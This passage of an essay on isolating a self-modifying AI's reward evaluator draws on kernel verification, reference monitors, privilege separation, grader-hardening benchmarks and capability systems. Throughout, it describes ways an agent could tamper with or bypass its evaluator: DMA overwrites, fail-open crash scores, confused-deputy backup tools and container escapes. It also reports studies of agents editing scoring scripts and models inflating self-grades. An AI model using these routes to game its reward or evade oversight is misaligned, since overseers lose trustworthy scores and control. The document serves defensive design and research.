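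This proof took 10,500 lines and much less work than the 2009 proof, because Sewell and colleagues could reason about the short specification and rely on the earlier proof to carry the result down to the C code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) puts the effort at 7.4 person-months. It puts the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code, and estimates that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line. Changes to the kernel require more proof work. After the team added one simple system call, repairing the proof took less than a week of work, but adding interrupts and page tables took 1.5 to 2 person-years of new proof.

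The integrity theorem applies only to policies that don't give the program making the call full control over another component, since there would then be little point in separating them. An updater that can stop, rewrite and restart the evaluator has that control, so the engineers would have to verify the updater's code. Sewell and colleagues face the same problem with a small trusted program that reconnects networks. They apply the theorem to every other program and analyse this one separately.

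The theorem protects the evaluator from the mind but does not limit what the mind does to itself. Sewell and colleagues write, "We always consider components permitted to reconfigure themselves arbitrarily." This condition matters more than the earlier ones for a self-editing mind.

Both proofs also rest on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as the model predicts, so the proofs don't cover faults that change memory without a write, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. People have reviewed the assembly code, the startup code and the code that manages the processor's caches and TLB, but the proofs assume all of it is correct.

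The assumption most likely to fail at the pump station is the one about direct memory access. Network cards and disk controllers often write to memory directly, bypassing the page tables in the steps above. If the mind controls the driver for the station's network card, it may be able to make the card overwrite the evaluator with an incoming message. The monitor would never run, because the mind would not have run a forbidden store instruction. The engineers should keep such drivers out of the mind's control and verify them, or use hardware that restricts where each device can write.

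The seL4 project reports that testing and use since 2009 have revealed no functional correctness defects in the kernel's verified code. But people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. A patient mind looking for a way around the monitor would do best to start there. These gaps may be shrinking. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) use AI agents to verify a kernel against a much more detailed model of the computer, which covers page-table translation, the TLB, direct memory access and power failures.

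### What watching a program can enforce

Even a monitor with no bugs can enforce only certain rules. Schneider considers monitors that watch a program run one step at a time and stop it if the next step would break a rule. He asks which rules such a monitor could enforce if it sees only what has happened so far, not what will happen or what might have happened.

Let $\sigma$ be one complete run of the program, finite or infinite, and $\tau$ a finite run. Write $\sigma_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$, and $\tau\sigma$ for $\tau$ followed by $\sigma$. The monitor needs a test $\hat{P}$ that it can apply to each run by itself, and the test has to satisfy two conditions:

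$$
\begin{aligned}
\neg\hat{P}(\tau) &\Rightarrow \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)\ \text{ for every } \sigma\\
\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) &\Rightarrow \neg\hat{P}(\sigma_{\le i})\ \text{ for some } i
\end{aligned}
$$

The condition on the top line means that nothing the program does later can undo a violation. If it could, the monitor could not determine whether to stop the program or wait. The condition on the bottom line means that every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, so there is a point at which the monitor can stop the program. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each forbids some specific bad event. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

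"The mind never writes to the reward code" is a safety property, because every violation involves a write at a definite moment. "The mind eventually repairs every broken pump" isn't a safety property, because however long a pump has been broken, the mind might still repair it later. Adding a deadline of three days makes it one, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the mind wouldn't get the pump repaired in time.

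The engineers' real aim is for the reward to depend on the water delivered. This is a different kind of rule because no single run can show whether it holds. If the log contains a score of 0.6, the evaluator may have calculated it from the flow records, or it may return 0.6 every day. To tell which, we would need to know what the evaluator would have returned for a different flow. Schneider gives rules about leaking information as an example, because they also require comparing different possible runs.

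A monitor can partly avoid the problem by enforcing a stricter rule that implies the intended one. The pump engineers could forbid every write that might break the link between water and reward, including writes to the flow records and the log. Such rules combine easily, because several monitors running together enforce all of their rules. But stricter rules also block harmless actions, and the strictest rule blocks every action. Later researchers showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class, but these monitors still observe only one run at a time.

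### Permitted edits that make the reward irrelevant

Suppose the pump mind saves a copy of its parameters, then adds a routine to its own code that restores the copy every morning. The evaluator still returns correct scores, and each night the learner adjusts the parameters to match. The routine then undoes the adjustment, so the reward no longer affects what the mind does. The mind could get the same result by changing the learner, but here it has written only to its own memory, which the matrix allows.

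If the engineers added a rule against restoring old parameters, the mind could compute nearly the same values another way, or add code that ignores the parameters. No checker can recognise every edit that makes the reward irrelevant, because such a checker could also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. To test a program X, the mind would propose an edit that runs X in the background and, if X ever finishes, starts restoring the saved parameters every morning. This edit makes the reward irrelevant exactly when X finishes, so the checker's verdict on the edit would settle whether X finishes. A real computer has finite memory, so the question can be answered in principle, but finding the answer could take longer than the pumps' working life.

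Checking can still be useful if the checker rejects every edit it cannot classify, though it will then reject some good edits too. The engineers have to decide how many good edits they are willing to lose.

### Which self-edits to allow

The simplest policy is to refuse all self-edits. The engineers change the mind's access to its own parameters from "read, write" to "read", so only the learner can modify them. The page table enforces this, so the restoring trick fails. But the mind also can't make useful edits, such as speeding up its code.

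The ban is incomplete because a mind needs some memory it can write to, at least for notes and plans. If it follows instructions in its notes, writing a note can amount to editing itself. EURISKO worked this way, since its rules were editable records. A kernel can block machine code in writable pages from running, but it can't stop a mind from reading a note and doing what it describes. Erasing the notes every night would limit this, but the mind would then forget which pumps it had already inspected.

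Another policy allows only edits from a fixed list that the engineers have examined. The list might let the pump mind change how much memory it uses for maps or switch between two route-planning programs. The monitor can stay small because it only has to compare each request with the list and refuse anything not on it. But 20 independent on-off settings give 1,048,576 possible versions of the mind, and engineers who tested each setting separately will have tried very few of them. If they know that two settings are dangerous together, the monitor can record that the mind has used one and refuse the other. Schneider gives a similar example in which a program may send messages only until it reads a certain file.

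The most permissive policy accepts any edit that comes with a proof that it is safe. Schneider describes a method of this kind, proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. At the pump station, the engineers would write down a property that every version of the mind must have. The mind, which no longer has write access to its own code, would write new code and a proof that the new code has this property. A small program would check each step of the proof, and the updater would install the code only if the check succeeded. The engineers wouldn't have to trust the mind or know how it found the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

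A proof can also cover every possible run of a program, so Schneider's limit on monitors does not apply to proofs. In principle, a mind could prove that its new code will still respond to the learner's changes, which no monitor could establish by watching the code run. The updater will refuse some safe edits because the mind cannot find proofs for them.

Until recently, writing proofs would have taken too much work to make this practical for most software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes proofs for the proof assistant Coq, inside a framework that accepts a proof only if Coq's small checker does. The agent proved everything it was given, including all 318 statements in a collection where earlier language-model provers had proved only about one in eight. A mind that can edit its own code well may therefore be able to write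 the proofs too.

The harder part is deciding what to prove. The page table already enforces the property that is easy to state precisely, that the new code never writes to the reward code. The engineers want to prove that the reward still matters to the mind's behaviour, which is hard to put into a formula. If their formula requires only that the code reads the reward's parameters every morning, the mind can read them and then ignore them. Klein and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in the seL4 proof, which cannot guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. This is harder for a mind whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, because nobody has a practical way to prove much about what such a mind will do.

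For the pump station, a mixture is probably best. Only the learner should change the learned parameters. A short list can cover routine settings, and the engineers can demand proofs for new code where they can state the property they want. They should refuse everything else, even though they will lose some improvements.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program, also requires proofs but uses a different standard. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, code and utility function, and searches for a proof that some rewrite would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

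If such a machine's utility were the total reward it received, and it could write to the evaluator, it could rewrite the evaluator and justify the change with a valid proof. Requiring a proof protects the reward code only if the engineers chose the theorem for that purpose.

It also matters who can change the checker. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for this work cannot prove its own consistency. A mind that wanted to replace the checker therefore could not use the checker's own logic to prove that an equally strong replacement would accept only true statements. The engineers can avoid this problem by letting the mind read the checker but never write to it, as with the reward code.

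## Privilege separation: running the mind and its evaluator as separate processes

A reference monitor can protect the evaluator only if the operating system can distinguish the evaluator's actions from the mind's. It can't do this in the pump station's starting layout, because the mind, evaluator and learner run as a single process. The kernel gives each process its own memory and one set of permissions, so code from the mind's files can overwrite the evaluator's data as easily as its own. The access matrix describes the program as if the engineers had already divided it into parts. Privilege separation is the usual way to divide it, and the best-known example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers over a network.

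### OpenSSH's monitor and worker

OpenSSH's server needs special permissions for a few jobs, such as checking passwords and signing messages with the server's private key. It used to keep those permissions throughout every connection. The same process also decrypted, decompressed and parsed whatever strangers sent it, so a bug in any of this code could give a stranger full control of the machine.

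Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a second process, the worker, which has almost no permissions. The worker runs under an otherwise unused account and sees an empty directory in place of the file system. It handles all the network traffic, and when it needs something privileged, it has to send the monitor a request. A login with a password goes like this:

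1. The worker requests some numbers for setting up encryption, which are in a file it can't open. The monitor reads the file and sends a suitable set.
2. The worker sends a hash, or short digest, of the messages exchanged so far. The monitor signs it with the server's private key and returns only the signature.
3. The worker sends the user name. The monitor checks whether this user may log in, and stores the name.
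4. The worker sends the password, and the monitor replies that it is right or wrong.
5. If it is right, the worker passes its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new worker with that user's permissions and no others.

Every request starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit type number. The monitor has a table of the types it accepts at each stage. It accepts some of them, such as the signing request before login, only once. An invalid request makes the monitor shut down, which ends only the attacker's connection.

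The monitor returns results without revealing the secrets used to produce them. An attacker who has taken over the worker can get a signature but not the key, and can test a password but not read the password file. Some logins require the user to answer a random challenge. The monitor generates this challenge itself, because a hijacked worker could otherwise present an old challenge with an answer it had already seen.

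After the split, about 68% of OpenSSH's code, including libraries, ran without special permissions. Provos and colleagues changed about 2% of the existing 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. The split would have limited the damage from several earlier bugs, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also limited the damage from bugs that nobody knew about when Provos and colleagues built it.

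OpenSSH still uses this basic design. Miller (2011), in *sandbox pre-auth privsep child*, pointed out that a hijacked worker could still open network connections and look for bugs in the kernel. By then the worker no longer had to open any files or connections, so it needed very few system calls. Miller proposed having the operating system refuse the rest.

### The pump station as separate processes

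At the pump station, the mind takes the worker's place and the evaluator takes the monitor's. An attacker of OpenSSH first has to find a bug in the worker, but the mind controls its own process from the start. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH* advise designers to assume that the attacker already controls the worker and can send the monitor any request, and this assumption is true of the pump mind. The share of code that runs without permissions therefore matters much less than it did for OpenSSH. The protection depends on the kernel and on the part of the evaluator that reads the mind's messages.

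Miller's restriction is also harder to apply to the pump mind. An OpenSSH worker mostly processes messages, while the pump mind runs programs, edits files and controls machinery. The mind therefore needs many more system calls, and each one exposes more kernel code in which it could look for a bug.

The engineers have to start the processes in the right order. In OpenSSH, the privileged process starts the worker and takes away its permissions before any of the stranger's data arrives. If the pump mind started the evaluator, it could choose which file to run as the evaluator or which libraries that file loads. A small supervisor program that only the engineers can change should therefore start the mind, the evaluator and the learner, each under a different account. Separate accounts are needed because, on many Unix systems, a process can attach to another process of the same user as a debugger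 and rewrite its memory.

The evaluator needs very little from the mind. The program that reads the meters supplies the flow records, and a timer can start the daily scoring. If the engineers want to give extra credit for repairs, the mind can send a list each evening of the pumps it says it has repaired, and the evaluator can check whether the flow at those pumps has risen. For a station with 40 pumps, a message in OpenSSH's format needs four bytes for the length, one for the type and at most 40 for the pump numbers.

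The evaluator first reads the length, which covers the type and the pump numbers, and rejects the message if the length is outside the range 1 to 41. It does this before allocating any memory, because a four-byte length can be more than four billion. It then checks that the message's type is a repair list and that this is the day's first message. Finally, it rejects the list if any pump number is below 1, above 40, or repeated. A few lines of code can do all of this, and a person can check them in minutes.

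The memory mistake is easy to make. Houlamy and colleagues found it in one of their own graders, which allocated memory based on a number from the agent's side. Treating a message as code is even worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that the grader for part of AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, passed some answers to a function that runs text as a program. An agent could use this to run its own code with the grader's permissions, which defeats the purpose of separating the two. The pump mind's message has only numbers in fixed places, so there is nothing to run, but the mind can still send false numbers.

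Information also flows from the evaluator to the mind, because a mind that learns from its reward has to receive it. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents submit programs to a hidden grader and see a score each time. On one task, four agents made 596 submissions. Repeated scores can reveal what a grader rewards.

A daily score with two decimal places carries at most about 6.7 bits of information, so 10,000 of them carry at most about 8 kilobytes. That would be enough to reveal a fixed schedule of surprise inspections. If the evaluator has to keep something secret, it should pick a new secret each day, much as OpenSSH issues fresh challenges, so that learning yesterday's secret doesn't help.

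### What score to give after a crash

The engineers also have to decide what score the mind gets when the evaluator crashes or runs out of time. If the mind can cause a crash, it can get that score at any time.

Suppose the mind would earn 0.9 on half of its days and 0.3 on the other half, for the usual average of 0.6. If it crashed the evaluator on every bad day, its average would depend on the rule for crashes:

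| Rule after a crash | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leave the day out | 0.9 |
| Repeat the last valid score | 0.9 |
| Give the long-run average of 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Give 0 | 0.45 |

Only the last rule removes the reason to cause crashes. Security engineers call this failing closed and would say the other three rules fail open. The score after a crash has to be the lowest the evaluator can give, which isn't always 0. Under Holtman's scheme of very large penalties, a crash that scored 0 would let the mind escape a penalty of 2 million.

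Real graders often fail open. Wang, Li and colleagues found that MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, catches any error during scoring and records no score, and later code does not treat the missing score as a failure. Qu and colleagues found a similar bug in a grader they had borrowed, which skipped any test case on which a submitted program failed. A program that crashed on all the hard cases was therefore scored on its average over the easy ones. The researchers changed the grader to count each failure as the worst possible result.

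Running the evaluator as a separate process doesn't solve this problem. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined six standard isolation mechanisms against seven requirements for a trustworthy score. Grading in a separate environment removed most of the exposure on four of the requirements, but none of the six mechanisms helped with graders that fail open.

Giving 0 after every crash would make the learner penalise the mind even for power cuts. SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues built for grading coding agents, counts an error as a failure if it occurs in the part that the agent's code controls. An error in the trusted machinery makes the attempt invalid, and an invalid attempt never counts as a pass. Because the flow records survive a crash, the pump engineers can also repair the evaluator and score the day late, giving 0 only when the mind's message caused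 the crash.

### Evidence for taking the score out of the agent's hands

The simplest test of separation varies where the reward comes from and needs no operating system. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories in one sentence. In one version, the model graded its own answer, and this grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside check. A third version had the outside check and no self-grading.

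When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With the outside check and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades were the reward and by about 0.55 when they weren't. On the other two tasks, the excess was around zero or negative when the grades didn't affect reward. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so inflating grades did not always replace learning the task.

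The 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence, because Africa and Ting measured the accuracy of summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary, and even good summaries rarely score close to 1. But this affects both versions, so the gap between them is still good evidence that control of the reward caused much of the inflation. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

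Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, studied agents that could edit files, including the script that computed their score. The agents had to improve models for credit risk, image recognition and the classification of film reviews. Atinafu and Cohen compared four set-ups, first with scripted attacks:

| Set-up | Changing the evaluator works | Training on the test data works |
|---|---|---|
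| No protection | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator locked | No | Yes |
| Test data blocked | Yes | No |
| Both protections | No | No |

The results were the same in all 120 runs of each set-up for each of two language models. "Locked" here means that a clean copy of the scoring code, kept outside the agent's workspace, computed the score. The agent could still edit its own copy, but this didn't change the score. The same arrangement would work for the pump station, where writing "return 1" in a file that isn't used for scoring wouldn't change the mind's score.

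Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents instructed only to improve the score. These agents changed the evaluation in half of the runs. The changes raised their reported scores when the evaluator was unlocked but never when it was locked. None of the agents touched the test data. Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

The tampering rate of 50% is a poor guide to how often other agents would tamper. The language models were small, and the study counted any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The rate was the same for both models, and two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, so one design may have changed the script every time and the other never. The lock's effect is more certain because it follows from where the score was computed.

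BenchJack, an auditing tool that Wang, Li and colleagues built, gives a better picture of what capable attackers can do. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark does its grading, search for eight kinds of flaw and write a working exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a tested agent. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. These results don't measure how often ordinary agents exploit such flaws.

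A coding agent patched each of these benchmarks, and BenchJack then attacked it again. Almost all of the old exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had good isolation and structured handling of the agent's output. Up to two more rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. Patches did little where the agent and the grader shared an environment, as in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The pump engineers should therefore separate the evaluator before they fix individual bugs.

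### When the evaluator has to run the mind's code

So far, the pump evaluator has only read records and short messages. Suppose the engineers also ask the mind to write a new control program for the pumps, and want to reward the mind according to how well the program performs in a simulation. The evaluator then has to run code that the mind wrote. If this code runs inside the evaluator's process, it has the evaluator's permissions.

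One remedy is to copy the program to a clean environment and run the tests there. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tried this on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. They then hardened the graders with a loop in which one AI agent looked for exploits and another repaired them. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one doing the hardening, cheated successfully in these shares of its attempts:

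| Attacker | Original grader | Separate environment | Separate and hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the grader's source code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| With the grader's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader stopped more than half of the uninformed attacks but almost none of the informed ones. The pump mind counts as an informed attacker because it can read the evaluator's code.

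A clean environment helps so little because the agent's work still runs in the place that produces the verdict. Zheng and colleagues give an example from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in isolation, but the agent's file contained a setting that turned off part of Lean's checking, so an invalid proof got full marks.

SplitBench addresses this by also separating the running of the tests from the judging of the results. One of its tasks is to add a feature to a small programming language, so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". SplitBench grades it in three places:

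1. Working: the agent edits the language's interpreter in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies out the files it changed, within limits on their location, number and size. Running programs and changes to the tests stay behind.
2. Running: SplitBench adds the copied files to a fresh copy of the original environment, which has no network access. A small program called the adapter receives the expression but not the answer. It runs the expression through the agent's interpreter and reports what came out.
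3. Judging: a separate process, the Oracle, holds the expected answers. It compares the reported value with "ace" and decides whether the agent passes.

SplitBench treats everything in the running stage as under the agent's control, including the adapter. The Oracle takes only values and compares them itself, so falsely reporting that the tests passed achieves nothing. The report must be a single piece of structured data with fixed fields and a maximum size. Each group of tests gets a fresh environment, so that code from one group can't interfere with the next. If a report makes the Oracle crash, the agent fails that group. The grading code can be public, and only the expected answers and a random seed have to stay secret.

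For the pump station, this means running the simulator separately from the mind's control program. At each step, the evaluator would send the current water levels to the environment where the control program runs, and get back a pump speed within a fixed range. It would then calculate the resulting flow in its own process. If the simulator ran in the control program's environment, the program could change the simulated flow directly.

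### How SplitBench performed

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two benchmarks to SplitBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, which has longer software engineering tasks. The agents converted 180 of 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. Reviewing agents found something to correct in 173 of the 180, including security problems in 67.

The team then had SplitBench and the original graders score the same work. The two agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, and none of the 18 disagreements came from an error in SplitBench or in a conversion. In 12 of them, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. In another five, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes.

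During conversion, the agents also prepared 429 attacks that tampered with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because Houlamy and colleagues only admitted a conversion to the study if it rejected all of its prepared attacks. The original graders' failures are more informative, since they show how easily the same attacks got past graders already in use.

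The harder test used Claude Opus 5.5 as an attacker, with one attempt at each of the 180 tasks. It could read all of the grading code but not the expected answers. The model's safeguards stopped 12 attempts. Of the 168 that it completed, SplitBench rejected 126, or 75%. The other 42 passed without solving the task, for these reasons:

| Cause | Passes |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original benchmark | 33 |
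| Answers already public | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 3 |
| Error in converting the task | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 |

One of the weak tests was for a task that asks for the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in a dataset. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted a file with every number below ten million. This is gaming rather than tampering, and no boundary between processes can prevent it, because the expected answer stayed secret and the comparison ran as written. Weak tests accepted unsolved work on 34 of the 180 tasks, including those from a round in which the attacker had only a description of SplitBench's design.

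In the three faked implementations, the agent's code took over the adapter and returned the right values without implementing the feature the task asked for. In one, it passed the calculations to an existing library. The Oracle can check values but not how a program produced them. The conversion error was simpler, because a comment in the grading code revealed the answer.

### What SplitBench's threat model leaves out

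The finding of no flaws in SplitBench also depends on the limits placed on the attacker. Its instructions prohibited it from escaping its container (the isolated environment in which it worked) and from attacking the host machine or the network controls. Houlamy and colleagues added these limits because the attacking model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. They reviewed the code for the network controls and the container settings separately. Their threat model assumes that isolation holds, and it excludes leaks through hardware timing, misuse of websites that the agent may visit, answers that are already public, and weak tests.

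The isolation assumption is the most worrying one for a long-lived mind. Houlamy and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the machine running it. On a machine with such a flaw, an agent could get past all of SplitBench's boundaries at once. The pump engineers could put the evaluator on a second computer, so a bug in the mind's kernel would not directly expose the evaluator. The mind could still attack the second computer through the network connection and the code that reads the mind's messages.

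SplitBench also can't grade the pump mind's main job, which is keeping a town's pumps working. That job involves producing a running service and needs a trusted record of effects elsewhere. SplitBench grades what a program outputs during a test and doesn't support tasks with either requirement.

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a design for tasks of this kind. The agent can act only through channels that record what it does, and a separate program that the agent can't reach signs each record as the action happens. A verifier without network access later checks the records and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent met every requirement. At the pump station, signed flow records would keep the mind from secretly rewriting yesterday's readings, but it could still pipe the same water past a meter twice and get a validly signed reading.

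## Capabilities: limiting what the mind and its helpers are able to change

Running the pump mind and the evaluator as separate processes stops the mind from writing to the reward code directly. But the updater can still write to it, and other helper programs, such as a backup tool or a debugger, may be able to as well. These helpers take requests from both the mind and the engineers, so the mind may be able to get one of them to change the code for it.

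Capabilities are the best-known remedy. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and permits specific operations on it. A program can act only on objects for which it has a token, and it must choose which token to use.

### Tokens and access lists

Most operating systems keep an access list with each file, recording who may do what to it. The reward code's list might let the updater's account write and the mind's account read. When a program asks for a file by name, the kernel checks the list for the account the program runs under.

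Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a different arrangement in 1966, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. In their design, the supervisor (roughly, the kernel) keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies which actions are permitted on it. The program refers to an object by the entry's position in its own list. If none of the pump mind's entries points to the updater's files, the mind has no way to refer to them. A program can pass an entry to a computation it started, with the same permissions or fewer. The verified kernel seL4 also uses capabilities.

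*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capability lists are not equivalent. People often think they are because access lists store the columns of the access matrix and capability lists store its rows, but the matrix leaves out how programs name things and how permissions change. With access lists, a program can name a file it has no right to use, and another program may then use the file on its behalf. Access lists must also name their subjects in advance. In practice they name user accounts, and every program running under an account gets all of that account's permissions. A capability system can give two runs of the same backup tool different permissions. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later proved formally that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

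Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for permission that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a keyless door that opens when the right person walks up.

### Hardy's confused deputy

The classic failure of ambient authority happened around 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells "a nearly true story" about the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the compiler's own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

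The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had its license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy couldn't find a good check to add to the compiler. Users needed it to write in other directories, and some might have had legitimate access to SYSX. Banning the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until someone added the license. The staff then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own permissions and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two hats. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

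The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, and it had no way to indicate which one to use for a given write. With capabilities, it would hold one token for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no token for it, so the compiler doesn't need to check permissions.

### The pump mind's deputies

Suppose the station's backup tool can write to any file, because it may have to restore any file. The mind saves a settings file that actually contains a scoring function returning 1, then asks the tool to restore it to the evaluator's location. The tool has permission to write there, so it replaces the evaluator. Similarly, the mind could give a debugger the evaluator's process number and ask it to change one variable.

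If the station used capabilities, the mind would have to give the backup tool a token for writing to the destination. The mind's token for the reward code permits only reading, so the restore would fail. The debugger would also need a token for the process it was changing, and the mind has none for the evaluator.

The updater is a harder case because it needs its own token for writing to the reward code. If it took any file the mind sent and tried all its tokens until one worked, the mind could confuse it as easily as the Tymshare user confused the compiler. Miller and colleagues therefore say only that capabilities make it possible to write deputies that can't be confused. The pump engineers can avoid most of the difficulty by using two updaters. One installs changes to the mind's code and has no token for the reward code. The other installs changes to the reward code and takes no requests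 from the mind.

Helpers that are AI agents may be easier to confuse because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Semgrep, predicts that such agents will make confused deputies more common and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

### Who can change the reward code

With two updaters, the station's capabilities might look like this:

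| Holder | Capabilities | Way to change the reward code |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Read the reward code; send requests to the backup tool, debugger and mind updater | None |
| Backup tool | Read all files; write to the backup store | None |
| Debugger | Control the mind's process | None |
| Mind updater | Write to the mind's code | None |
| Reward updater | Write to the reward code through a forwarder | Only while the forwarder is on |
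| Engineers' console | Switch the forwarder on and off; send files to the reward updater | Through the reward updater |

To restore a file, the backup tool needs a further token from whoever makes the request.

A capability can also permit something narrower than writing. Flow meters drift, so the engineers may need to adjust a calibration factor every month. A small program could hold the write token and give engineers a token that can only set this factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Anyone who misused it could raise the mind's average score from 0.6 to 0.66 at most. The limit has to apply to the factor itself, because if the token allowed changes of up to 10% from the current value, six changes in a row would raise the score from 0.6 to the maximum of 1.

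Miller and colleagues explain that engineers can end a capability's use even though its holder keeps the token, by a method that Redell described in 1974. They are answering the common objection that nobody can take a capability back. The forwarder in the table is a small program that passes the reward updater's requests on to the reward code's file. When the engineers switch it off, the updater's token no longer gives access to the file, and neither does any copy that the updater has passed on. The engineers can leave the forwarder off except during an update. Switching it off doesn't undo changes already made.

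Another objection is that capability systems can't stop programs from passing tokens around. In 1984, W. E. Boebert described an attack on a system with two levels of secrecy. A low-level program has a token for writing to a low-level segment of memory, and it stores the token in that segment. A high-level program, which may read the segment, picks up the token and uses it to write secrets into the segment, where low-level programs can read them. Miller and colleagues point out that this works only if tokens are ordinary data. In nearly all capability systems, reading data and reading tokens are separate operations, and a program can pass a token only to a program that it already has a token for.

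This separation is especially important for a mind that learns. If a capability were just a secret string, the mind might see it once in a log and remember it for years. Keeping the tokens in the kernel prevents this.

### Capabilities in hardware

CHERI is a processor design that applies the same idea to every pointer, or memory address that a program stores. An ordinary pointer is a 64-bit number, so a program can calculate any address and try to write there. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) explains that CHERI replaces this number with 128 bits that hold the address, the bounds of the memory the pointer may reach and the permitted operations, plus a separate bit that marks the pointer as valid. If a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the hardware clears the validity bit and the pointer stops working. A program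 can narrow a pointer's bounds but cannot widen them.

Page tables can protect only whole pages and apply to a whole process, whereas CHERI can protect a few bytes and separate parts of one process. The pump engineers could use CHERI to confine the code that reads the mind's daily message. If this code had pointers only to the 45-byte message and a small result, the mind could not reach the scoring function by exploiting a bug in it.

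*CAPIO* (2025) describes another feature, sealed capabilities, which a program can carry but cannot use or alter until an authorised program unseals them. On Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, an attacker can't forge one even by exploiting a kernel bug. But an attacker who had taken over the kernel might not need to forge anything, because the kernel holds powerful capabilities.

Old pointers can also expose the reward code. If the mind gives up a block of memory and the system later loads the reward code there, the mind's old pointer is still valid, so the system has to find and cancel such pointers before it reuses the memory. *PICASSO* (2026) reports that this slowed a standard set of programs by 11% on average with an existing method and 5% with its own. Memory use rose by up to 80%.

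Other overheads are less clear. The database study found that pointers on Morello take up twice the space but that copying data was not noticeably slower. *BLACKOUT* (2025) measured an average slowdown of 23.5%, but this includes an extra protection that keeps secrets from affecting a program's memory accesses and timing. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *TechReport* that CHERI's effect on performance "remains understudied". For an evaluator that runs once a day, even a 23.5% slowdown would hardly matter.

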